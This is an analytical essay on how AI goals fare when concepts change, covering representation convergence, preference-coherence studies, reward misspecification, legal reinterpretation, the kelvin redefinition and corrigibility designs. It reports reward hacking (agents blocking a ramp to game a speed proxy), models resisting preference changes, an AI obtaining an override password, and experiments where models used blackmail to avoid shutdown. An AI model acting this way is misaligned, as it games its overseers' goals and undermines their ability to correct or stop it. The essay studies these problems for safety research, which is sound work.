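The theorem on natural latents guarantees, under strict conditions, that a new model will contain a counterpart for an old concept. Experiments can test how often this happens when those conditions aren't met. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed, in their "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that more capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if one learned from text and another from images. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by measuring whether models place the same items close together.

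One way to compare how two models represent the same set of items is to list, for each item, the ten others that each model represents as most similar, and count how many appear on both models' lists. With 1,000 items, two unrelated models would share about 1% of each list by chance.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. For example, comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer networks, and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. Gröger and colleagues corrected for size by shuffling the items, so that one model's representation of a dog might be paired with the other's representation of a teapot, and using the shuffled scores as a baseline. Most of the convergence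 in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared. Models still had the same items as neighbours, even across text and images, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that the measures are inconsistent with each other. Agreement about neighbours is the safest part of the claim, because it survives the correction and *From Plato to Aristotle* doesn't dispute it.

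Raw similarity scores can be misleading. On one common measure, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained networks with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. It also compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These models were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, and most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

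If two models agree on which things are similar, that would help a designer carry a goal from one to the other, but the models could still disagree about where a concept ends. Both may represent a wolfdog as close to a husky and a wolf, yet differ on whether an order to protect dogs covers it. The tests also use existing pictures and texts, so they can't show how models would classify something still unknown, as jadeite once was.

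*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence doesn't determine what a representation is about. Suppose two models have perfectly matching features that respond to horses and to cows in fog. The features might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "horse or cow in fog" and always be right. A goal that used such a feature would be ambiguous in the same way. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind an agent would use to pursue a goal.

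### Whether stated preferences become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, choosing the values that best fitted this formula:

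$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If $x$ has an average utility of 1, $y$ has 0, and both variances are 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose $x$ 76% of the time.

A single utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to choose in cycles, like Omohundro's traveller with his three cities. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in under 1%. As models grew larger, they valued gambles closer to the average value of the prizes, and their utilities became more similar to each other's.

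In one experiment relevant to goal retention, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to rank those futures. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank a future lower if it reversed a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The experiment also concerns changes in preferences, not in concepts. A model might object to a future in which it prefers fewer lives saved, but not to learning that "life" includes viruses.

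Critics doubt that such answers reveal values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when a language model is allowed to say that it is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues have a partial defence, because they present each pair of options in both orders, so their method counts a model that always picks the first option as indifferent. But coherent choices don't have to express values. Someone who always picks the outcome that comes first in the alphabet will never choose in a cycle, even if they don't care about any of the outcomes.

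Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions and changed only the format, for example by listing the answers from "Not at all important" to "Very important" instead of the other way round. The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

It can also be unclear what a model's choice is about. *Utility Engineering* asks which "state of the world" the model would prefer. A model could take this as asking which news it would rather hear, instead of which people it would save. The paper claims that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but when a reader reworded the options to say who would die as well as who would live, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. The model had learned nothing new between the two versions, so a change in its stated preferences after a discovery wouldn't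 by itself show that the discovery had changed its values.

### From preferences to behaviour

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to act on their choices. Each model chose between two questions, or between two pieces of professional work, and then started on the one it had chosen. More capable models again chose in cycles less often. For the questions, the correlation between capability and cyclic choice was −0.67.

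Part of that trend may come from models that mostly choose an option by its position. The positions were random, so such models produce cycles about as often as coin flips would. Without the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the professional work. The second is too weak to distinguish from no trend among 13 models. Wang and colleagues consider the full results more representative, because cyclic preferences are incoherent whatever their cause. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but a model that always picks the first option may have no preference between the tasks, which is a different problem from having conflicting preferences.

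Developers probably didn't intend some of the preferences. Models chose the longer version of a task more often when the task was creative than when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices with the same method as *Utility Engineering*, and these utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low, depending on the version.

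Three language models that couldn't see the promises judged the entries. They preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the outcome's rank made no detectable difference. An agent that prefers one outcome could still do its best for both, but the models that wrote the entries had room to improve. Entries they wrote after a direct appeal for greater effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. The sponsor's promise did affect their work when it was to fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no sponsor.

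Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues in which models' stated preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A stable ranking of outcomes therefore seems to predict some of a model's choices without working as a general motive. Such a ranking is weak evidence that current models have final goals of the kind the argument for goal retention assumes.

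### The same aim in different terms

The best-known experiments on goals stated in the wrong terms are older and used much simpler agents. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations with nine faulty reward functions, or proxies, and scored the results with the true reward, the one they wanted. They call four of the faults "ontological", meaning the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept.

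| Simulation | True aim | Proxy | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes and little acceleration | High average speed replaces short commutes | Falls suddenly |
| COVID policy | Low economic, health and political costs | Leaves out political costs | Falls suddenly |
| Blood glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Low health risk | Falls, with no sudden shift |
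| Riverraid, a video game | A high score | Surviving while shooting as little as possible | Doesn't fall |

In the traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars joining a busy road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Suppose there are 20 cars. If the last one merges, all 20 drive at 94 kilometres per hour. If it stays on the ramp, 19 drive at 100 and one doesn't move, for an average of 95. Blocking the ramp gives a higher average speed, but the passenger in the stopped car never reaches their destination.

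Average speed was a tolerable substitute for commute time under the policies that small networks could find. A larger network found a policy, blocking the ramp, under which it was not. This resembles the example of the town whose two officials agreed until a builder offered a new paving material, except that blocking the ramp had been possible from the start.

Pan and colleagues mostly varied the size of the networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000, but they also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. In these tests too, more capable agents tended to get less of the true reward. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement was harmless as networks grew, but true reward eventually fell when the agent trained for longer. Whether a proxy looks safe can therefore depend on which kind of capability the designer tests.

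Four proxies, three of them harmful, are too few to estimate a general rate, and the label "ontological" covers quite different faults. Average speed and commute time are two ways to measure congestion, but the COVID proxy omits something the designer cares about. In the glucose simulation, the two rewards could reflect the priorities of two different patients. The larger network reduced dangerous drops in blood sugar by giving more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The treatment cost more overall, but a rich patient might gladly accept that.

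Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing them with one they trusted. For the average-speed proxy, their best detector gave a harmful agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, and again found that training on a proxy could lead to poor results on the true reward. They were studying how to prevent this, not how it varied with network size.

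In these experiments, the designers stated the goal in different terms before training began, and the reward stayed the same throughout. The agents didn't discover that a concept was wrong. The results are strong evidence that a substitute goal can fail as an agent becomes more capable, but they aren't evidence about what happens to a goal when the agent's own ontology changes.

### The missing experiment

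None of these studies gives an agent a known goal, replaces the concept it depends on, and measures what the agent does next. Lauro Langosco and colleagues came closer in 2022, when they trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level, and then moved the coin. The agents often ran past it to the end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" no longer referred to the same place, like "third from the left" and "next to the right end" in de Blanc's corridor, but the agents hadn't learned anything new about coins.

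A more direct test could use a language model that runs a simulated mine and is told to dig up as much "ostrite" as possible. The word is invented, so the model couldn't copy what people did about jade. The manual describes ostrite as a green stone that burns in lamps. The mine contains equal amounts of two green minerals that the model can't tell apart at first. After 100 loads, a new instrument shows that there are two minerals and only one burns. From then on, digging more of one means digging less of the other.

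Before the experiment starts, the author of the instruction would write down what she wanted the stone for and which mineral she would accept, and keep the note from the model. Some authors would want lamp fuel and others green ornaments, though all would give the same instruction. The researchers could then take four separate measurements:

- whether the model's internal activity distinguishes the two minerals
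- which mineral it says it would prefer to deliver
- which mineral it digs, or whether it stops to ask
- whether the result matches the author's note.

The last measurement is the nearest to what the goal meant, though the author's note may record a decision and not an earlier intention.

The experiment needs two comparison groups. In one, the instrument reveals something irrelevant, such as that both minerals are slightly magnetic. In the other, the model knows about both minerals from the start and gets the same instruction. If it digs 80% lamp mineral both in that group and after a mid-task discovery, the ambiguous word explains the result and the change of ontology added nothing. Distinguishing 50% from 60% reliably would take about 390 runs per group. The runs should use many different invented substances, because results from a single story would mostly reflect the details of that story.

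Other versions of the experiment could cover more ways a goal can fail. Two stones with different names might turn out to be the same mineral, or all the "ostrite" in the manual might turn out to be dyed quartz. To test whether reflection changes a model's judgement about its goal, researchers could ask some copies of the model to write down what they think the instruction was for before they continue digging, and compare them with copies that continue at once. Repeating the experiment with models of different sizes would show whether more capable ones match the author's note more often.

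The researchers would also have to distinguish a change in the model's goals from a change in its beliefs. A model might dig only the burning mineral because it now interprets "ostrite" more narrowly, or because it wrongly expects the other mineral to run out. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) offers a method that might help. The method uses a model's stated beliefs, and preferences inferred from its choices, to work out how much of a bad result comes from each. The models tested did not fully maximize expected utility, so the inferred preferences would be only approximate.

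Even a clear result would apply mainly to machines that try to do what somebody meant. A language model that digs lamp fuel may be guessing what the author wants, whereas Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer pursues diamonds regardless of what anyone wants. Researchers could test something closer to the diamond maximizer by writing a utility function over the states of an agent's model and then replacing the model. They would know the agent's goal exactly, but they would also have to supply the rule for translating it into the new model, so the experiment would mostly test their rule. An agent that acquires its goal through training might develop its own rule, but the lemma from Friedl and colleagues implies that the researchers may not know which goal the agent had before they changed its concepts.

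## How laws, measurement standards and AI specifications handle changed meanings

Legislators, measurement scientists and AI companies write instructions that have to keep working after the concepts in them change. In some cases the concepts have already changed, and people have had to decide what the instructions now require.

### Whale oil in New York

In the early nineteenth century, New York State required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all "fish oil" sold in the state, to protect buyers from contaminated oil. Inspectors could impose a $25 penalty for each uninspected barrel. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, in *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty, and Judd replied that whale oil isn't fish oil.

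Carl Linnaeus had classed whales as mammals in 1758, but the science of classification was still young. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and chemistry, testified for Judd that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. Maurice's lawyers argued that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. The jury decided for Maurice after 15 minutes.

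A juror could have accepted everything Mitchill knew about whales and still voted this way, because the question was what the legislature had told inspectors to inspect. The law's purpose also supports the verdict, since selling contaminated whale oil cheats a buyer as much as selling contaminated cod oil does. If LaPorte is right about open texture, zoologists had refined the meaning of "fish" for their own use, and the legislature hadn't agreed to the change.

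Judd asked for a new trial. The judge, Richard Riker, knew a new bill was coming and delayed his decision. The new law required inspection only of oil from fish livers. Riker inferred that the old law must have covered more than that, including whale oil, and refused the request. His inference is shaky, because legislators could have written the same words whether they were narrowing a law that had covered whale oil or correcting what they thought was a jury's misreading. But the new law did settle which oil they wanted inspected from then on, which further study of whales could not have done.

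### Bumble bees in California

California's Endangered Species Act of 1984 protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant" in serious danger of extinction. In 2018, conservation groups asked the state's Fish and Game Commission to list four species of bumble bee, and the Commission accepted them as candidates. Growers' organisations sued, pointing out that the Act doesn't mention insects. A trial judge agreed, but in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Commission could list the bees as fish.

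The court relied on a definition of "fish" elsewhere in the state's Fish and Game Code. Until 1969, that definition covered fish, mollusks and crustaceans. Legislators then added invertebrates and amphibians so that officials could control the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and frogs. The definition applies throughout the code unless the context requires otherwise, so it can include bees, which are invertebrates.

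The judges acknowledged that fish, in the everyday sense, live in water, and that the scope of the legal definition was ambiguous. They resolved the ambiguity partly by applying a rule that courts should interpret this Act liberally. They also had a precedent in the Commission's 1980 listing of the Trinity bristle snail, a land animal that the Commission could only have listed by counting it as a fish. The Act of 1984 kept the existing listings.

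The other side had good arguments. If "fish" already includes amphibians, the Act didn't need to list amphibians separately. The bill had also named invertebrates at first, but the state senate removed the word. A senate committee took this to mean that no invertebrate could be listed. The state's wildlife department, which had supported including the word, decided that removing it made little difference because the Commission already had the power to list them. The deletion can therefore support either view of what the legislature wanted. In 1998 the state's Attorney General had consulted zoological categories and concluded that insects were ineligible, though the court noted that he hadn't considered the earlier listing of an invertebrate.

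| Reading | Is whale oil "fish oil"? | Is a bumble bee a "fish"? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Yes, according to Maurice's lawyers | No |
| Zoologists' meaning | No | No |
| Purpose of the law | Probably, if the aim is to keep contaminated oil off the market | Yes, if the aim is to save any native animal in danger |
| Court's decision | Yes | Yes, under the code's own definition |

The California Supreme Court voted six to one not to review the case, the Daily Journal reported in *3 justices insist they don't think bees are fish* (2022). Three of the justices said the decision didn't mean they agreed that bees are fish, and JD Supra reports that they invited the legislature to address the question.

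In 1969 legislators broadened the legal definition of "fish" to regulate the harvest of sea creatures, and 15 years later they used the word in a law about extinction. Bees came to count as fish under that law, although nobody had discovered anything new about bees. A programmer can make the same mistake by changing a shared definition without checking every program that relies on it. Giving "fish" an official definition protects it from changes in zoology, but doesn't ensure that the definition suits each new law.

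Courts are also slow. California officials disagreed in 1980 about whether butterflies could count as fish, and the appeal court did not rule on the question until 2022. Legislators can leave some words open because somebody will eventually rule on the hard cases, but until then officials have to act on a guess or do nothing.

### A new definition of the kelvin

Scientists who maintain measurement standards can plan a change of definition years ahead. From 1954 they defined the kelvin, the unit of temperature, as 1/273.16 of the temperature at the triple point of water, where ice, liquid water and vapour exist together. Laboratories reproduced this temperature in sealed glass cells of very pure water.

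The word "water" was not precise enough. Natural water contains heavier and lighter isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen in proportions that vary by source, and these differences shift the triple point by a small fraction of a thousandth of a degree. In 2005 the international committee in charge specified an isotopic composition close to that of ocean water. The committee faced much the same question as the diamond machine did about carbon, but it had the authority to choose an answer and a purpose to guide its choice.

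In May 2019 the definition of the kelvin stopped depending on water. It now fixes the Boltzmann constant, $k$, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly $1.380649 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. In a gas such as argon at temperature $T$, the average energy of an atom's motion is $\tfrac{3}{2}kT$.

To keep the new kelvin the same size as the old one, physicists first measured $k$ in old kelvins. One method uses the speed of sound $u$ in a gas such as argon at very low pressure, where $m$ is the mass of an atom:

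$$u^2 = \frac{5kT}{3m}$$

At the triple point of water, sound travels through argon at about 308 metres per second. The old definition made $T$ exactly 273.16 there, so physicists could calculate $k$ from $u$ and $m$. Before agreeing to the change, the committee's advisers wanted an uncertainty in $k$ below one part per million and results from at least two fundamentally different methods, in case one had a hidden error. By 2017 physicists had reduced the uncertainty to 0.37 parts per million.

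The sound experiment measures only the product $kT$. Under the old definition, $T$ was exact at the triple point and $k$ was uncertain. Fixing $k$ moved the uncertainty to $T$. The best estimate of the triple point is still 273.16 kelvins, but it now has an uncertainty of about 0.0001 kelvins ($273.16 \times 0.37 \times 10^{-6}$), and a better experiment could revise it. "Keep this sample at the triple point of water" and "keep this sample at 273.16 kelvins" used to be the same goal by definition, but now they could turn out to differ very slightly. Hardly anyone has to choose between them, because the practical scale of 1990, which laboratories use to calibrate thermometers, still assigns exactly 273.16 kelvins to the triple point.

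This worked because physicists had both concepts at once and could measure the new one in terms of the old one. It helped that temperature is approximately a natural latent, so very different instruments could give consistent readings. Physicists also chose when to change the definition, but a designer whose machine revises its own concepts during training may learn of the change only after the old version has stopped running.

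### What AI developers write

Companies that train language models publish descriptions of how the models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic says that it intends words like "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean. It acknowledges that everyday moral language may be indeterminate or confused, and leaves that question open. Where the constitution needs interpreting, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the company's explanations and broader intentions.

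The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells a model to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. It puts less weight on the model's own understanding of "good". It ranks instructions by who gave them and forbids the model from pursuing goals beyond those the instructions imply.

Anthropic can be wrong about ethics and still use "good" to refer to the right thing, just as, on the causal theory, "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen even though the phlogiston theory was false. This works only if "good" refers to something definite. If it is more like "jade", which covers two different minerals, several readings may be equally coherent. Coherence alone also doesn't guarantee a decent reading, as Petersen's example of the coherent Caligula illustrates, though Anthropic's explanations and examples rule out many bad ones.

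Anthropic also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the arguments, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These rules trade some flexibility for predictability. They only partly avoid the problem of changing meanings, because somebody still has to decide whether an unfamiliar technology counts as such a weapon.

### Options for a designer

Suppose a museum tells a machine to buy jade, and the machine learns that some of the stones on sale are jadeite and others nephrite. What it does next depends on how its designer set the goal.

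| How the designer sets the goal | What the machine does about jadeite | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By sensor readings | Buys any stone that passes the old scan | It may be able to fool the scanner |
| By whatever "jade" truly refers to | Tries to work out whether the word covered jadeite | There may be no answer |
| By several possible interpretations, each with a probability | Prefers nephrite, which fits both readings | The right interpretation may be missing |
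| By asking people | Asks the curator | It has to recognise the curator, and the need to ask |
| By accepting corrections | Carries on until the curator corrects it | The curator has to notice |

De Blanc objected to defining goals by sensor readings because an agent may learn to manipulate them. The eudiometer suggests another problem with such goals. A goal defined by its readings would have remained unchanged when chemists replaced phlogiston with oxygen, but physicians who pursued it would not have made any town healthier.

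A goal that refers to the true concept depends on the machine's judgement about what the concept is. This is attractive if the machine knows more than its designer, but risky because a machine confident in its own theory of jade, or of goodness, has a reason to overrule a person who disagrees.

Keeping several interpretations makes a machine more likely to ask. Suppose it finds a piece of jadeite and estimates a 70% chance that the museum would accept it. Buying the stone is worth 10 if the museum accepts it and −20 if it doesn't, so buying at once has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. If asking reduces the value by 1 and the machine buys only after a yes, asking first has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 1 = 6$. A machine that was certain of its interpretation would never ask, because it would expect asking only to reduce the value.

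*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an earlier result of the same kind, the off-switch game. An agent that wants to satisfy a person, but is unsure what she wants, will let her switch it off because her decision is evidence about what is best. Hudson points out that this works only if the agent is already trying to satisfy her. Similarly, a machine that is unsure what "jade" means has a reason to ask a curator only if it thinks her answer is relevant.

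Yudkowsky raised another problem with asking people: a machine told to consult its programmers has to find "programmer" in its model too. If its old model described programmers as made of fundamental carbon atoms, discovering quantum fields could leave it with nobody to consult just when its goal had stopped making sense. The designer could identify the programmers by a password instead, but then the machine would obey anyone who had the password, including itself if it obtained the password. A more ordinary version of the problem could arise when software writes most of a company's code, since the machine might then count other software as its programmers.

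### Accepting corrections

A machine may also fail to notice that it needs to ask, so its designer will want to be able to correct it. Hudson calls a goal "corrigible" if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid changes that people make through designated channels. One of the reasons he lists for making such changes is that people's wishes may change, possibly because of something the AI has told them.

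His main example is an agent that has to reach a target in a simple grid. On the way it crosses a square where it may receive a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere prevents such requests. If the designer penalises the agent for refusing a request, it will go out of its way to press the button, and if she rewards it for accepting, it will try to trigger requests.

Hudson's solution starts by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it never pays to press the button. It then scores each action as if the agent had refused, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

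$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(i = 1)$$

Here $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the value, under the original goal $G$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while refusing updates. The term $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses, and $\delta$ is the bonus.

Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 to the original agent if it refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, while the detour to the button is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent now scores 10.1 for going straight there and accepting, 10 for going straight there and refusing, and at most 9.1 for the detour. It therefore goes straight to the target and accepts any request to shut down. Because it receives its score when it chooses an action and doesn't care about later scores, it gains nothing by protecting its future goals.

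Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. Under some assumptions, the new agent also achieves the original goal as well as the old agent would have, until the first update request arrives. This matters for the argument for goal retention because it suggests that an agent can pursue nearly any goal effectively without having a reason to protect it. However, the design doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates by a method that has no downside for the agent, so Hudson recommends ensuring that every method has at least a small one.

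The proof takes the set of possible states as given, so it doesn't cover a full ontological crisis. If $G$ is undefined in a state, $Q_G$ may be undefined too, which would leave the agent with no score to maximize there. The agent's model also has to represent which signals came through a designated channel, so Yudkowsky's worry about programmers applies here.

Accepting corrections also doesn't help if nobody sends any. Armstrong thought the most dangerous distortion of a goal was one that people would find hard to detect, and willingness to accept corrections doesn't make an agent easier to inspect. A designer would do better to combine the methods. The machine could ask her whenever its interpretations would lead to different actions, and she could still correct it when it was confident but wrong. It would also help if she settled how the machine recognises her before its model changes,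 while she can still check.

### The Specification Trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that revising a fixed specification from time to time isn't enough. In his view, no fixed statement of values, whether it is a utility function or a written constitution, can keep a very capable and independent system aligned with human values. He gives three reasons:

- Facts about what people choose don't determine what anyone ought to do.
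- Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale on which to weigh them, a view he takes from Isaiah Berlin.
- An AI system changes the world it works in, so the concepts in its specification will stop fitting that world.

He accepts that each problem has partial remedies, but argues that these remedies undermine each other. For example, a designer can avoid putting values on one scale by giving a system several separate objectives, but those objectives may change meaning as the system operates.

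Spizzirri argues that a specification fails at "closure", the point at which it stops responding to the activity it governs. He thinks retraining a model every month replaces one fixed target with another. He wants systems whose continuing interaction with people lets them revise the concepts they use to understand values. He doesn't object to fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor.

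Only his third reason concerns ontological crises, and his examples don't support it well. He says that "transparency" split when systems learned to give clear explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. But people could tell an honest explanation from a merely plausible one long before language models existed. He also thinks "consent" split once a system could win people's trust and then obtain their approval for almost anything, though courts have long set aside agreements obtained by abusing someone's trust. In both cases the designer seems to have chosen a poor test for a concept that people already had, which is a common and serious mistake but different from a concept splitting.

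The other two reasons aren't specific to fixed specifications. Spizzirri admits that an open system must also choose between liberty and equality when they conflict, and replies that it can choose case by case and revise the choice later. But a fixed rule can also require a system to ask people about each such conflict, although he is right that people couldn't answer every question from a very fast system.

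Hudson also cites experiments in which AI models misbehaved when they were given tools and more independence, including by resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments are good evidence that behaviour during training is an unreliable guide to behaviour elsewhere. They don't show that the models' specifications had gone out of date, since no concept in the specifications had changed.

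The kelvin is a counterexample to any general claim that a series of fixed definitions must fail. Each definition was closed in Spizzirri's sense until a committee replaced it, and thermometers kept working throughout. He could fairly answer that temperature isn't a moral value, and that thermometers don't change the world faster than a committee can revise a definition. His argument is strongest for systems that do change the world that fast, because a correction that takes years, as the one for the bees did, would come too late.

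Spizzirri calls his prediction "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty", and says the strongest objection to his paper is that "open specification" may only be a name for a solution nobody has found. An open system could also drift towards values nobody wanted, or people could manipulate it. Judging whether its new concept of consent was an improvement would require a standard, which would itself be a specification. He recognises this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.
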